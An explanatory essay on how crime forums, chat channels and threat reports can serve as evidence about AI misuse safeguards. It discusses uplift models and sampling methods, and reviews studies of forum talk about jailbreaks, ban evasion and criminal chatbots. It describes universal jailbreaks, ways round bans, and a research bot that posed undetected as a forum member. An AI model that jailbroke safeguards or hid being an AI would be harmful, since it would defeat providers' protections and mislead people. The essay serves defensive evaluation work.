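# What attacker forums and threat reports can show about AI safeguards

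## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the claims to be tested

Companies that offer large AI models to the public try to stop people from using them to write malware, defraud strangers or work on a biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits such misuse of a deployed model, and the provider is the company that runs the model and its safeguards. People who want to defeat safeguards talk to each other on crime forums, in chat channels and on ordinary social media. An adversary community is any place where people share, sell or discuss ways to misuse AI models. Providers, security firms and government agencies publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe misuse they have detected.

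Forum threads and misuse reports are attractive as evidence because they concern people who have their own reasons to attack, spend their own money and sometimes give up, whereas laboratory tests measure what hired attackers manage in a set time. But the threads are also full of boasting, outdated tricks and fraud. In addition, "the safeguard works" can mean at least five different things, and a thread that refutes one of them may have no bearing on another, so it helps to settle the meaning before reading the threads.

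### What a safeguard consists of

Developers seldom rely on one safeguard and are adopting a strategy called defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this strategy as combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does limited damage.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run.) An identity check at sign-up makes it hard for someone with a banned account to open another. An input classifier, which is a separate AI system, reads each request and rejects harmful ones. The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, so it may decline those the classifier lets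 through. An output classifier then reads the question and answer together and can still block the answer. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also patches the system every 24 hours, updating the model and classifiers with jailbreaks that the output classifier caught, bounty hunters submitted or somebody posted online.

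Real systems combine safeguards in a similar way. Anthropic's 2026 post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, for example, lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, lacks nearly all of these because no provider stands between the user and the model.

People in adversary communities usually write about one layer of safeguards at a time. A screenshot of a harmful answer is evidence about refusal training and classifiers at one moment, but it doesn't show whether the account was banned soon afterwards. A complaint about another ban is evidence about enforcement, and the model may have answered every question before the ban. Anyone who cites such a post should be able to name the layer it concerns.

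What the provider was trying to block matters just as much. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four classes. Ransomware, malware development and the exfiltration of stolen data are prohibited uses. Exploit development and penetration testing are high-risk dual use, which Anthropic also expects to block until it can better limit access to known good actors. Scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests and blocks a large fraction only as a "safety margin" against letting more harmful ones through. Debugging and patching are benign. So a user who posts a transcript of Fable 5 scanning a public website may have got past the safety margin, or may have made a request that the safeguards allow. These particular classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, or attempts to coax the model into revealing its system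 prompt (the provider's standing instructions to it). Hobbyists like to show off system prompts they have extracted, though Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

### Jailbreaks, red teams and uplift

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks only produce a single rude sentence. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into one the model answers as it would with no restrictions. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attack testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares it to a recipe. Researchers care more about these than about one-off jailbreaks because serious harm tends to need many exchanges with a model, and a universal jailbreak can be reused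 in all of them.

Universal jailbreaks still work on some of the newest systems. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, one of its authors tested four frontier models and, by combining simple public techniques, broke two of them with tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Jailbreaks range from narrow to universal, so Anthropic scores breadth by the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which a technique works, with zero for one that works on a single vulnerability. Narrow jailbreaks can still have serious consequences. An alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. A forum post shows at most that the one prompt in the screenshot worked, however broad its author claims the jailbreak is.

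A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, assigned to attack a safeguard in order to measure it. A red teamer and a forum member may type the same thing, but a red team has a known number of members, a task list, a time limit and a grader, so its failures count as data along with its successes. Nobody knows how many forum members tried an attack, failed and never mentioned it.

Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Clymer and colleagues turn it into a formula, and the formula is useful here because it has a distinct slot for each kind of evidence. The yearly risk in a given situation is

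R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts at some large-scale harm, D the expected damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to put in, and p(t) the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model available minus the risk without it. Safeguards enter through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

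Here r is the number of harmful requests, Q is the rate at which an attacker could use answers from an unguarded model, and E(r) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as with an unguarded model, but later by E(r).

In an invented example, an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the work would take 20 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 80 that they would have had on day 20, and anyone who would have quit before day 80 never gets that far. If somebody then posts a universal jailbreak that takes an afternoon to learn, the 60 days shrink to an afternoon for everyone who reads the post. This is the main reason to watch adversary communities. Clymer and colleagues' model shows where a given piece of evidence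 fits, but they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also admit that some of its assumptions are false, perhaps including the assumption that only time deters attackers.

### Who takes part, and why

Crime forums exist on the open web and on the dark web, which people can reach only through anonymising software. Their members trade stolen data, malware and access to hacked networks, and treat AI models as another tool. They post to make money, or to build a reputation that later makes money. This gives a member with a good jailbreak a motive to keep quiet, because the provider can patch a method once it is public. Public posts are therefore likely to over-represent jailbreaks that members no longer need, or claim to have but never did. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases one sees differ systematically from those one does not. It affects every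 source of this kind in one direction or another.

Telegram and Discord channels share some members with the forums but differ as sources. Conversation moves faster, much of it is invitation-only, and an administrator can delete a channel along with its history. Some channels are for hobbyists, while others do little more than advertise for one seller.

The typical jailbreaker on Reddit and X is a hobbyist, with motives ranging from curiosity and sport to irritation with a model that will not write a violent scene for a novel. Hobbyists want an audience, so they publish jailbreaks that criminals would keep secret, and they include the prompt. Most intend no harm, but Clymer and colleagues point out that they may find and share a jailbreak that novices with worse intentions then pick up.

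Hobbyists' posts also give a skewed picture of how hard it is to jailbreak a model. Davies observes that breaking a model looks very easy on X, while some company papers make it look hard. Both can be accurate, because the difficulty depends on the type of request. When Davies's team attacked a single model, they needed about five hours to break its safeguards on biological misuse, which the provider had chosen to defend, and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A hobbyist who posts something toxic an hour after a launch has most likely got the model to comply in one of the easier categories.

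Access resellers sell accounts, including stolen ones, keys to a provider's API, or access to their own websites, which run on someone else's model. These products can get a buyer past an identity check, a regional restriction or a ban, but not necessarily past the model's refusal training. Resellers' descriptions of their products are advertising, and are only as reliable as other advertising.

Threat-intelligence reports come from defenders. A provider can read the logs of an account it has banned, which no outsider can. A security firm sees victims' networks and infiltrated forums but seldom the attacker's conversation with the model. Agencies see some of each. Those who write the reports are more careful than forum members, but they also have interests. A provider wants to look vigilant, and a security firm sells protection. The reports also cover only detected misuse, so the sample depends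 partly on the safeguard being examined.

### Five meanings of "it works"

Someone who asserts that a safeguard works may mean any of these:

1. No bypass exists.
2. The adversaries whom the provider has in mind cannot obtain one.
3. Obtaining one costs them a great deal of time or money.
4. What a bypass yields adds little to what other tools offer.
5. Actual harm from misuse of the model stays low.

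One of these claims can be false while another is true. For example, a free jailbreak may work on a model that contains no dangerous information, and harm may continue by other routes even when a model is very hard to break.

The claim that no bypass exists is the easiest of these to refute. One jailbreak from a public thread is enough if it passes a replay test, in which an investigator runs it against the current model and grades the output. Observing a community can't confirm the claim, because the absence of a posted jailbreak is equally consistent with a perfect safeguard, a jailbreak kept private, or a model nobody has tried to attack. Davies's team has also jailbroken every model it has tried to. Another counterexample from Reddit therefore adds little, and an investigator who stops there has refuted only a claim that few careful people believe.

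Whether the intended adversaries can obtain a bypass depends on who they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends first stating what the safeguards must achieve, and preferably also naming the threat actors and the assumptions. Clymer and colleagues do so, defining their adversary as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A working jailbreak would be evidence that a safeguard fails against such a novice if it were public and in a form a beginner can copy, or on sale at a price a beginner can afford. The strongest evidence would be detailed reports from several unconnected beginners that it worked. A long run of unanswered requests for a working method would suggest that the safeguard holds, as would experienced members telling newcomers to use another model. None of this evidence applies to a state intelligence service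 or a disciplined criminal group. They do not ask for help on Discord, so their absence from the threads is no sign that they have failed.

Attacker communities are most useful as evidence of how much money, time and skill it takes to beat a safeguard. Members quote prices, complain about how long a method lasted, and count the accounts they have lost. High prices, methods that stop working within days and tutorials that demand real skill all support the claim that the safeguard is hard to beat, while a free prompt that has worked unchanged for months is strong evidence against it. Communities also provide evidence about bans that laboratories cannot easily gather. Clymer and colleagues measure bans separately from the other safeguards, by adding the time each red teamer would have lost to a ban to the time they spent. Some ways of getting a new account are illegal, so the red team cannot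 try them, and the study relies on expert judgement instead. Forum members do try them, and discuss what they paid. However, an asking price doesn't show that anyone paid it, and sellers have a strong incentive to lie.

Testing the claim that a bypass adds little requires a comparison, and forum members rarely make one, so the evidence is indirect. If skilled members pay for jailbroken access to a guarded model when they could use an open-weight model for free, they presumably get something extra from it. If they mock the output and go back to their old tools, that suggests the bypass adds little. Beginners' enthusiasm is weak evidence either way, because people who could not have done the task without the model are badly placed to judge whether its answer is right. Anthropic accounts for this in its scoring. Output that needs an expert to separate the good from the bad scores lower on capability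 gain, because the attacker must still supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

An investigator also has to choose a baseline for measuring uplift. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools that exist at the time of the assessment. It gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have helped an attacker greatly in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it gives no gain today because every scanner finds it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, whether a model counts as dangerous in biology and chemistry depends on how much it helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. The baselines serve different purposes, since Anthropic is grading jailbreaks and OpenAI is grading models. But an investigator who adopts OpenAI's baseline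 will find uplift in outputs that any current open-weight model could match, where Anthropic's baseline may show none.

The choice matters a great deal because Anthropic's draft scheme gives a jailbreak with no capability gain the lowest of five severity grades, whatever its other scores. The other scores cover breadth, ease of weaponization (how little effort it takes to go from knowing the technique to running an attack) and discoverability, which is highest for a technique that is already public. Communities provide decent evidence on discoverability, some on ease of weaponization, and the least on capability gain, even though that score alone can determine the grade.

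Forums and threat reports can show almost nothing about actual harm. The harm falls on victims who are not in the chat, and forums reveal least about two quantities in the uplift formula, the number of attempts and the damage per success. Frequent, low-level crime is a partial exception, since people do brag about income from phishing, but rare catastrophes are not. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of such an event at one per cent and another puts it at five. A year without one has a probability of 99 per cent on the first view and 95 per cent on the second, so it shifts the odds between them by about four per cent. Settling the disagreement would take many such years, far longer than the model will be in use.

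Low harm would not prove much about the safeguard, because harm can also stay low when few people try to cause it. Total harm can also stay unchanged when the safeguard works as designed, because blocked attackers may move to another model, account, method or target, which is called displacement.

### Community evidence in official and technical documents

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists jailbreak prevalence as a possible test of safeguards. The appendix pairs each claim about safeguards with ways to check it. For robustness, the claim that users cannot elicit the dangerous capability, these include red-teaming, public bounties, benchmarks and "Prevalence of jailbreaks identified via monitoring and reports, in historical deployments". For usage monitoring, they include the time the company takes to patch a newly known jailbreak. OpenAI describes the list as illustrative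 and warns that it is not a definitive checklist.

The wording leaves important points unclear. "Monitoring" could mean monitoring only OpenAI's own traffic, and the reports could come from anyone. Prevalence is a rate, so it needs a denominator, which a provider can get from its logs but someone counting forum threads lacks. "Historical deployments" points to earlier releases, whose safeguards may differ from the current ones. The main text makes a commitment that is more useful to an outsider. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A well-documented forum finding could trigger this process. All of this comes from version 2, dated April 2025. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the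 company was preparing another version.

European rules come closer to mentioning adversary communities explicitly. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

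Under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories monitor a model after release for information on whether its risks might have become unacceptable. In the Future of Life Institute's web edition, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the seventh of eleven example methods covers software repositories, known malware, and "public forums, and/or social media for patterns of use". Signatories need only take the examples into account and may choose other methods. An invitation-only Telegram group is not obviously a public forum. "Patterns of use" is also broader and vaguer than bypasses, although the tenth example, information about breaches of a model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow, comes closer. Signatories also commit to safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to updating their report to the EU's AI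 Office when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. A universal jailbreak that circulates openly and takes little effort to use would seem to be such a ground.

The AI Security Institute is less specific about sources. According to the Institute's summary of its principles, a provider should state its requirements, list its safeguards, and then document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from red-teaming, tests on existing datasets or automated attacks, for instance, preferably with third parties gathering or assessing it. The provider should then plan regular reassessment, partly because new jailbreaks develop, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together are enough. The summary does not mention forums, but its list of evidence types is explicitly open-ended.

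Clymer and colleagues go furthest, though their research proposal binds nobody. Their red team keeps working after the model's release and may use any resource a novice could, including social media, black markets and a cash budget. If someone posts a jailbreak on the web, the red team should learn of it as quickly and easily as a misuser would. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. Community evidence thus becomes part of the red-team measurement. A red team that ignores the forums will overestimate E(r), because it will spend weeks looking for a jailbreak that a novice could copy.

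They also simulated how quickly a universal jailbreak would raise the risk. With example settings, a jailbreak that appeared suddenly and defeated every safeguard took three months to push the yearly risk past the acceptable threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time even with the model's full help. Their hypothetical developer allows itself one month to fix the problem or restrict access, which they concede would be far too slow for a harm that a jailbroken model could bring about in days. Even on the simulation's slower timeline, someone who checked the forums once a quarter could find the jailbreak just as the risk crossed the threshold, with no time left to respond.

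## Drawing a sample from forums and chat channels

Searching a forum for "jailbreak" will bring up members who boast that they have one and members who complain that none work any more. The search doesn't show which group is larger, or whether either resembles the people the provider is worried about. To support a claim about a safeguard, an investigator needs a sample of threads chosen by a stated rule, not just a few striking ones. Somebody else could then apply the same rule and see what it misses.

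To study forums and chat channels, researchers choose venues and search terms, draw a sample, read it, code it (label each thread by what it contains) and record what it doesn't cover. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) followed all these steps on an unusually large scale to examine how people on crime forums were taking up generative AI. Safeguards were only part of the question, but the study concluded that "guardrails", its word for safeguards, add real friction. The reliability of this conclusion depends partly on how the researchers chose the venues, search terms and sample.

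### Choosing venues

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, an archive of posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from crime forums. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii, 2026), which uses the same archive, puts its size at about 110 million posts by six million members of 36 forums. Some forums cover hacking in general, while others specialise in stolen accounts, video-game cheats, romance scams or tricking search engines. Hughes and colleagues leave the forums unnamed and alter every quotation to protect the posters, so nobody can check a quoted post by looking it up. However, the Centre licenses the data to academic researchers, so another team could rerun the search.

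Anyone can join the forums in the study, so the sample suits claims about novices, who have to ask their questions in places that will admit them. The paper says that its data give no insight into invite-only groups, closed groups or larger threat actors, so the sample isn't suited to claims about organised groups.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, partly fill this gap. They worked with Flare Systems, a threat-intelligence company that employs one of them. Its collection includes forums, such as XSS and Exploit.in, that admit people only by invitation or after vetting. Their sample is 163 threads from 21 forums, dating from January to July 2025. Four forums (XSS, BreachForums, Dread and Exploit.in) supplied 126 of the threads, and the other 17 supplied 37. None came from HackForums, the paper's example of a beginners' platform.

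The choice of venue affects the results. Dupont and colleagues rated 31.9 per cent of their threads as highly technical, meaning that contributors seemed able to design and run their own AI systems. Hughes and colleagues describe generally low levels of technical skill, and both teams are probably right about the forums they read.

When there is no directory of relevant venues, an investigator can use snowball sampling, which means starting from one venue and following its members' references to others. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) used this method in *All the Pieces Matter!* to choose boards on Dread, a large English-language forum on the anonymising network Tor. They started from its fraud board, ranked the other boards by how often people there mentioned them, and kept eight of the top 20, making nine boards including the fraud board. They excluded a board about operational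 security, for example, because it draws people from all over Dread. That is reasonable in a study of fraud, but someone studying how people get round account bans might want that board more than any other. Snowball sampling also can't reach a board that nobody at the starting point mentions.

Chat channels are harder to sample than forums, and these studies mostly leave them out. In November 2025 Flare collected more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels, yet all of Dupont and colleagues' threads came from forums. One difficulty is deciding what to treat as a single document. Hughes and colleagues combined each thread's title and posts, because replies often make no sense without the opening post. A chat channel has no thread boundaries, so the investigator has to choose where each document starts and ends, for example by taking every message within an hour of one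 that matches a search term. They should also save dated copies during collection, because the channel may disappear.

### Search terms

Hughes and colleagues published the thirteen terms they searched for, which include product names ("Claude", "Gemini", "Copilot"), general terms ("LLM", "generative", "machine learning") and a few ordinary words such as "prompt" and "model". If any post matched, they included its whole thread. This produced 808,526 threads. They then dropped those that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, leaving 97,895, the last from 10 December 2025.

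About 88 per cent of the matches were older than ChatGPT, which suggests that words like "model" were picking up many threads unrelated to chatbots. The study deliberately used a broad search and filtered the results later. This is better than searching too narrowly, because filtering can't recover a thread the search never returned.

The search can still miss relevant threads. The published keyword list doesn't include "jailbreak", "DeepSeek" or "Grok". Most threads about them will also contain "AI" or "model", so the loss is probably small, but the search could miss a terse request for a working DeepSeek jailbreak. The list is also in English, so it finds a Russian thread only if someone uses a product name or an abbreviation in Latin script. The date rule excludes any old thread whose members later began discussing chatbots. Hughes and colleagues accept this because they assume moderators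 make people open a new thread for a new topic.

Dupont and colleagues typed a question into Flare's AI-powered search tool: "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?" It returned 12,707 threads. They reviewed a machine-written summary of each and kept 163, or 1.3 per cent. An earlier evaluation had put the precision of Flare's system at 90 per cent, meaning that 90 per cent of the items it returned were relevant. That figure doesn't measure how many relevant threads the tool missed. They acknowledge this problem, especially for slang in languages other than English.

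They also excluded threads on AI-generated pornography and non-consensual intimate images, threads on automated cryptocurrency trading, and long lists of free AI tools. Excluding the sexual imagery makes sense in a study of how innovations spread among cybercriminals, but it means nobody can cite these 163 threads for or against safeguards on such images. Forums do contain evidence on that subject, since Hughes and colleagues found people selling AI-made nude pictures to order.

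### Three ways to pick threads, and why one misled

Hughes and colleagues had 97,895 threads, too many to read, so they selected some in three ways. They drew 300 at random, spread across forums and dates. They drew another 300 using a topic model, a program that groups texts by similarity, which had sorted the threads into 122 topics. Finally, they had an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-20b, label every thread. The labels covered people using "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language instructions), people discussing it, people who said it had changed how they worked, and people who said it had got them past a barrier, with "other" for everything else. The labelling took four days and put 2,603 threads in the first four categories.

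Two people then coded all 3,203 threads by hand. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions and spent about five hours browsing copies of the sites as a member would have seen them.

Hughes and colleagues write that the threads the language model picked would, taken alone, have given a "wholly misleading" picture, although they were longer, more detailed and more obviously relevant than the others. They were overwhelmingly about vibe coding because the prompt had asked for it, but vibe coding was a fairly small subject in the forums as a whole. The random and topic-based threads contained far more common uses of AI that did not appear in the model's selection at all. Across the whole study, AI was used mainly in get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud, such as mass-producing blogs for advertising money.

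An investigator studying safeguards could easily make the same mistake. If they ask a language model to find threads in which somebody gets past a safeguard, they'll miss the threads in which people gave up, or used a chatbot for ordinary code that no safeguard would block. Hughes and colleagues think that experienced coders often don't need a jailbreak, and that would be hard to learn from a collection of jailbreak threads.

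The model also labelled threads badly. About 80 per cent of the threads it picked were relevant, but it put almost every one in the wrong category. The researchers had tested it on 100 threads beforehand and thought the results acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads had either of the two labels they cared about most, for changed practice and for overcoming a barrier. In the full run the model gave the barrier label to 106 threads, roughly one in 920, which is too rare to test with a check of 100 random threads. It would have been better to read 50 threads from each label, plus a few hundred labelled "other" to see what the model had wrongly rejected.

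Random sampling can miss rare things. If one thread in a hundred contained a working jailbreak, a random draw of 300 would include none about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Finding none in 300 therefore only allows the investigator to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1 per cent of threads contain one. In a collection of 97,895 threads, 1 per cent is nearly a thousand, and one good jailbreak is enough to matter. Investigators therefore need random threads to establish what is typical and a targeted search to look for counterexamples, but they shouldn't pool the two. Some 81 per cent of the 3,203 hand-coded threads came from the language model's selection, so a percentage calculated over all of them would mean very little.

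Topic counts need similar care because they can miss relevant threads. When the researchers checked six boards on one site that were explicitly about AI, they found that the topic model had left 43.7 per cent of the threads unclassified. Threads on new subjects are especially likely to go unclassified, because the model needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic. A chart of jailbreak discussion could therefore miss the first weeks of talk about a new technique.

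### Reading and coding

Hughes and colleagues developed their themes as they read. Dupont and colleagues took most of their codes from a theory of how innovations spread and added others during the analysis, for a total of sixteen. Either approach works for an open question. An investigator with a specific claim about a safeguard can use a narrower set of codes that record which model and which layer the post concerns, its date, whether the poster reports a success, a failure, a request or an offer for sale, and whether they tried it themselves or are repeating what they heard. The last code excludes many posts. Hughes and colleagues found that talk of voice cloning and deepfaked video in social engineering was mostly discussion of news reports from the cybersecurity press. An analyst who counted those threads as confirmation of the news reports would be counting the same evidence twice.

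It also helps to choose the unit of analysis before counting. Dupont and colleagues rated technical skill by thread, and warn that one thread may include both experts and beginners. They report that the criminal chatbot WormGPT had 13 mentions across 50 threads, or 26 per cent. Help Net Security's news report on the study, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, gave this as 26 per cent of product mentions, which is a much larger claim because many threads mentioned several products. The paper's table makes this mistake easy, because the column is headed "Percentage of mentions".

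### What the Cambridge study found about safeguards

Hughes and colleagues report a lot of early excitement about "Dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers promote as unrestricted and suitable for crime. This talk has declined since early 2024, and discussion of how to jailbreak mainstream models has largely replaced it. Members had some early success with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 they became frustrated because working methods were increasingly hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many did say that DeepSeek's safeguards were lighter than those of the American models. The conversation then moved to well-established jailbreaks for offline open-weight models. Providers can't patch these models, but members found them slower, more demanding to run and generally much less useful.

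The researchers call this compelling evidence that guardrails make it harder for beginners to use AI in crime at scale. They acknowledge that this is an odd finding for a paper so critical of AI. They don't claim that guardrails stop determined people, but they say guardrails help even when they are fairly easy to get round, because the extra effort keeps small schemes from growing.

Here, "the safeguard works" means that it makes misuse take more effort for novices. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which announced the study, goes further and credits guardrails on the major chatbots with "significant effects in reducing harm". The paper sometimes mentions harm too, but the forums contain complaints about effort, and nobody in the sample was counting victims.

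The evidence on how much safeguards hinder attackers is uneven, too. The decline of Dark AI is very weak evidence by itself. One seller admitted that its product was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and customers might have lost interest in it because jailbreaking the real ChatGPT had become easy. The short life of jailbreaks is much better evidence, since it's hard to explain unless somebody is patching them. But this evidence covers only jailbreaks that people shared publicly. A jailbreak kept among three friends may last far longer than a week, and no sample of public threads would include it.

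To estimate E(r), the extra time that safeguards add to an attacker's project, an investigator also needs to know how long each jailbreak takes to find. Take the earlier invented attacker, whose questions would occupy 20 days with an unguarded model. If each jailbreak lasts five days, they need four. If each takes three days to find, the safeguards add 12 days, but if a friend passes on a new one every Monday, the safeguards add almost nothing. Hughes and colleagues report that people found the search difficult, but this is an impression from their reading, and they don't give a number of hours.

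### Whether other samples agree

The 163-thread study overlaps with the period of frustration and contains similar opinions. Members describe DeepSeek as more compliant and Claude as more resistant, and one tells people who recommend running models at home that they'll never get even one per cent of the power of a commercial one. Yet Dupont and colleagues found many members sharing detailed jailbreak prompts, and about an eighth of all the coded material concerned getting round safety features. They make no claim about the models themselves. Members' opinions of a model are evidence about its reputation, which may lag behind changes in its safeguards by months.

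Agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had sampled entirely different people. According to Hassane Amadou and colleagues, CrimeBB includes BreachForums, which supplied 27 of the 163 threads. Forum members also repeat each other, so a belief that DeepSeek is easy to jailbreak could start with a few people who tried it and spread to every forum in both samples.

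Surveying the same forums again is a better way to measure change, because the choice of venue then affects both results alike. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* revisits, a year later, a survey that the security firm published in November 2023. The first survey reported ten criminal chatbots like WormGPT. Over the following year Sophos saw only three new ones, and the advertised link to one of them didn't work. This fits the fall in Dark AI talk that Hughes and colleagues found. Sophos also saw a small shift towards actually using AI, mainly for spam and gathering public information about targets, but most forum members remained sceptical.

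Sophos gives figures to compare its counts with, which too few reports do. On one prominent Russian-language forum it saw fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, against more than 1,000 on cryptocurrency and over 600 threads selling access to hacked networks. Posts and threads aren't the same unit, so the comparison is rough, but without the other figures a reader couldn't tell whether 150 was a lot. Sophos's conclusion is also somewhat more believable because it doesn't help the company sell anything. The weakness is the selection of forums. Sophos describes them without naming them and warns that its findings may not apply to others.

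### The argument from silence

Much of the Cambridge study rests on what the researchers did not find. They saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software vulnerability, no serious malware for sale that incorporated a language model, and no market in AI agents for running criminal infrastructure. They accept that people may find something useful and keep quiet about it, but argue that if the gains were real, somebody would have tried to sell the method or show it off. Crime forum members have traded tools, guides and support for every earlier technique that worked, and anyone who could demonstrate a repeatable method would gain customers and prestige.

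It is reasonable to treat silence in the sampled forums as evidence against real gains, but the strength of that evidence depends on v, the chance that real gains, if they existed, would have left visible traces there. If there were no gains, there would be no traces of them, so silence multiplies the odds against real gains by 1/(1 − v). That factor is 10 when v is 0.9 but only 1.25 when v is 0.2, which is very weak evidence.

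For beginners, v should be high, because they ask for help in public and talk about what worked, and sellers advertise where they gather. If a cheap chatbot had turned thousands of novices into competent malware authors, it's hard to believe that open forums would show no sign of it. For a skilled group with a private method, v is low. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the more effective users may have a reason not to post. The two limits compound each other, since the people with most reason to keep quiet are also the most likely to be in the closed groups that CrimeBB does not cover.

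The one good check on the researchers' argument comes from the trades where they think AI did make a difference, such as search-engine spam, social media bots and romance scams. The forums were full of people swapping methods for those trades, so the sample can detect adoption when it occurs, at least among people of this kind. That supports a high v for low-level schemes, but v for ransomware crews remains as uncertain as before.

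Sundriyal and colleagues found a similar lack of discussion on parts of Dread. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 62 per cent were on the hacking board, and only eight were on the boards for exploiting banks and laundering money. This could mean that AI is of little use for such work, that it hasn't arrived there yet, or that people who do the work don't discuss it in a semi-public place. The researchers say they could not tell which from their data. Drawing no conclusion is safer when studying skilled operators, but it seems too cautious for beginners.

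A decline in discussion is even harder to interpret than an absence of it. Threads about using AI to write articles in bulk for ad-funded websites peaked early in the Cambridge data and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of success, because people shared tips until the methods worked and then had less to discuss. A decline in jailbreak talk therefore doesn't by itself show that jailbreaks have stopped working. The article threads may also have declined because some members left the business. From 2024, members complained that their income was falling, partly because Google had begun to answer searches with AI summaries.

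The threads posted before the decline show which explanation is more likely. If people were reporting successes and refining details, the method has probably become routine. If they were asking for anything that still worked and getting no answer, it has probably failed. The researchers' interpretation of jailbreak talk is convincing mainly because they found complaints, which a chart of thread counts would not have shown. An investigator who reports a trend should therefore read a random sample of threads from before, during and after the change.

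### Whose voices a sample carries

Sundriyal and colleagues counted 50,761 accounts on the nine Dread boards. They divided the boards into six stages of a fraud, from acquiring tools to laundering the proceeds, and found that the 8.8 per cent of accounts active in three or more stages wrote 48.4 per cent of all posts and comments. Eighty-nine accounts, active in nearly all six stages, wrote 6.8 per cent. A random sample of posts would give those 89 accounts as much weight as about 3,450 average accounts. Outside the 8.8 per cent, the median account had written two posts or comments and was active for less than a day.

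Twenty posts saying that jailbreaks no longer work might come from twenty people or from one frequent poster, so the number of posts alone doesn't show how many members say so. Investigators should record the author of every post they code, report the number of distinct accounts alongside the number of posts, and check whether the result holds when each account counts only once. Even the number of accounts may overstate the number of people, because one person may hold several.

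Very small groups create the opposite problem. Hassane Amadou and colleagues clustered the members of three forums by the similarity of what they wrote. On two of them, Cracked and BreachForums, more than 80 per cent of the clusters had fewer than 100 members, and a few, including one on ransomware, had between 7 and 16. The BreachForums data covered 119,260 members, so a random sample of 300 would have about a 4 per cent chance of including anyone from a group of 16. The researchers point out that methods that look for influential or highly active users also tend to miss such groups. The clusters should be treated with some caution, because the program groups people who write about similar things, whether or not they have ever spoken to each other, and a different language model produced noticeably fewer clusters from the same posts. Even so, a dozen specialists with a working universal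 jailbreak could belong to a large public forum and be missing from a sample of it.

Some forum messages aren't written by criminals. Dupont and colleagues warn that police and security analysts keep up false identities on these forums and have to post regularly to be believed, so they may have written an unknown share of the study's 2,264 messages. Some messages now come from bots, too. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes DarkBot, a program that joined conversations on Dread and one other forum and asked questions. It posted 213 messages in 104 conversations without being suspended or explicitly accused of being an AI. On average, an AI-text detector scored its messages as less suspicious than those of the forums' other users.

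DarkBot also obtained information that reading alone would not have revealed, including attack techniques people were already trying and details of active data breaches. This is direct evidence that a read-only sample underestimates what members know and will tell a stranger who asks. That doesn't justify asking in every investigation, because questions about a jailbreak can create the interest they are supposed to measure, and other researchers may then collect the replies as spontaneous talk.

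### Recording what the sample doesn't cover

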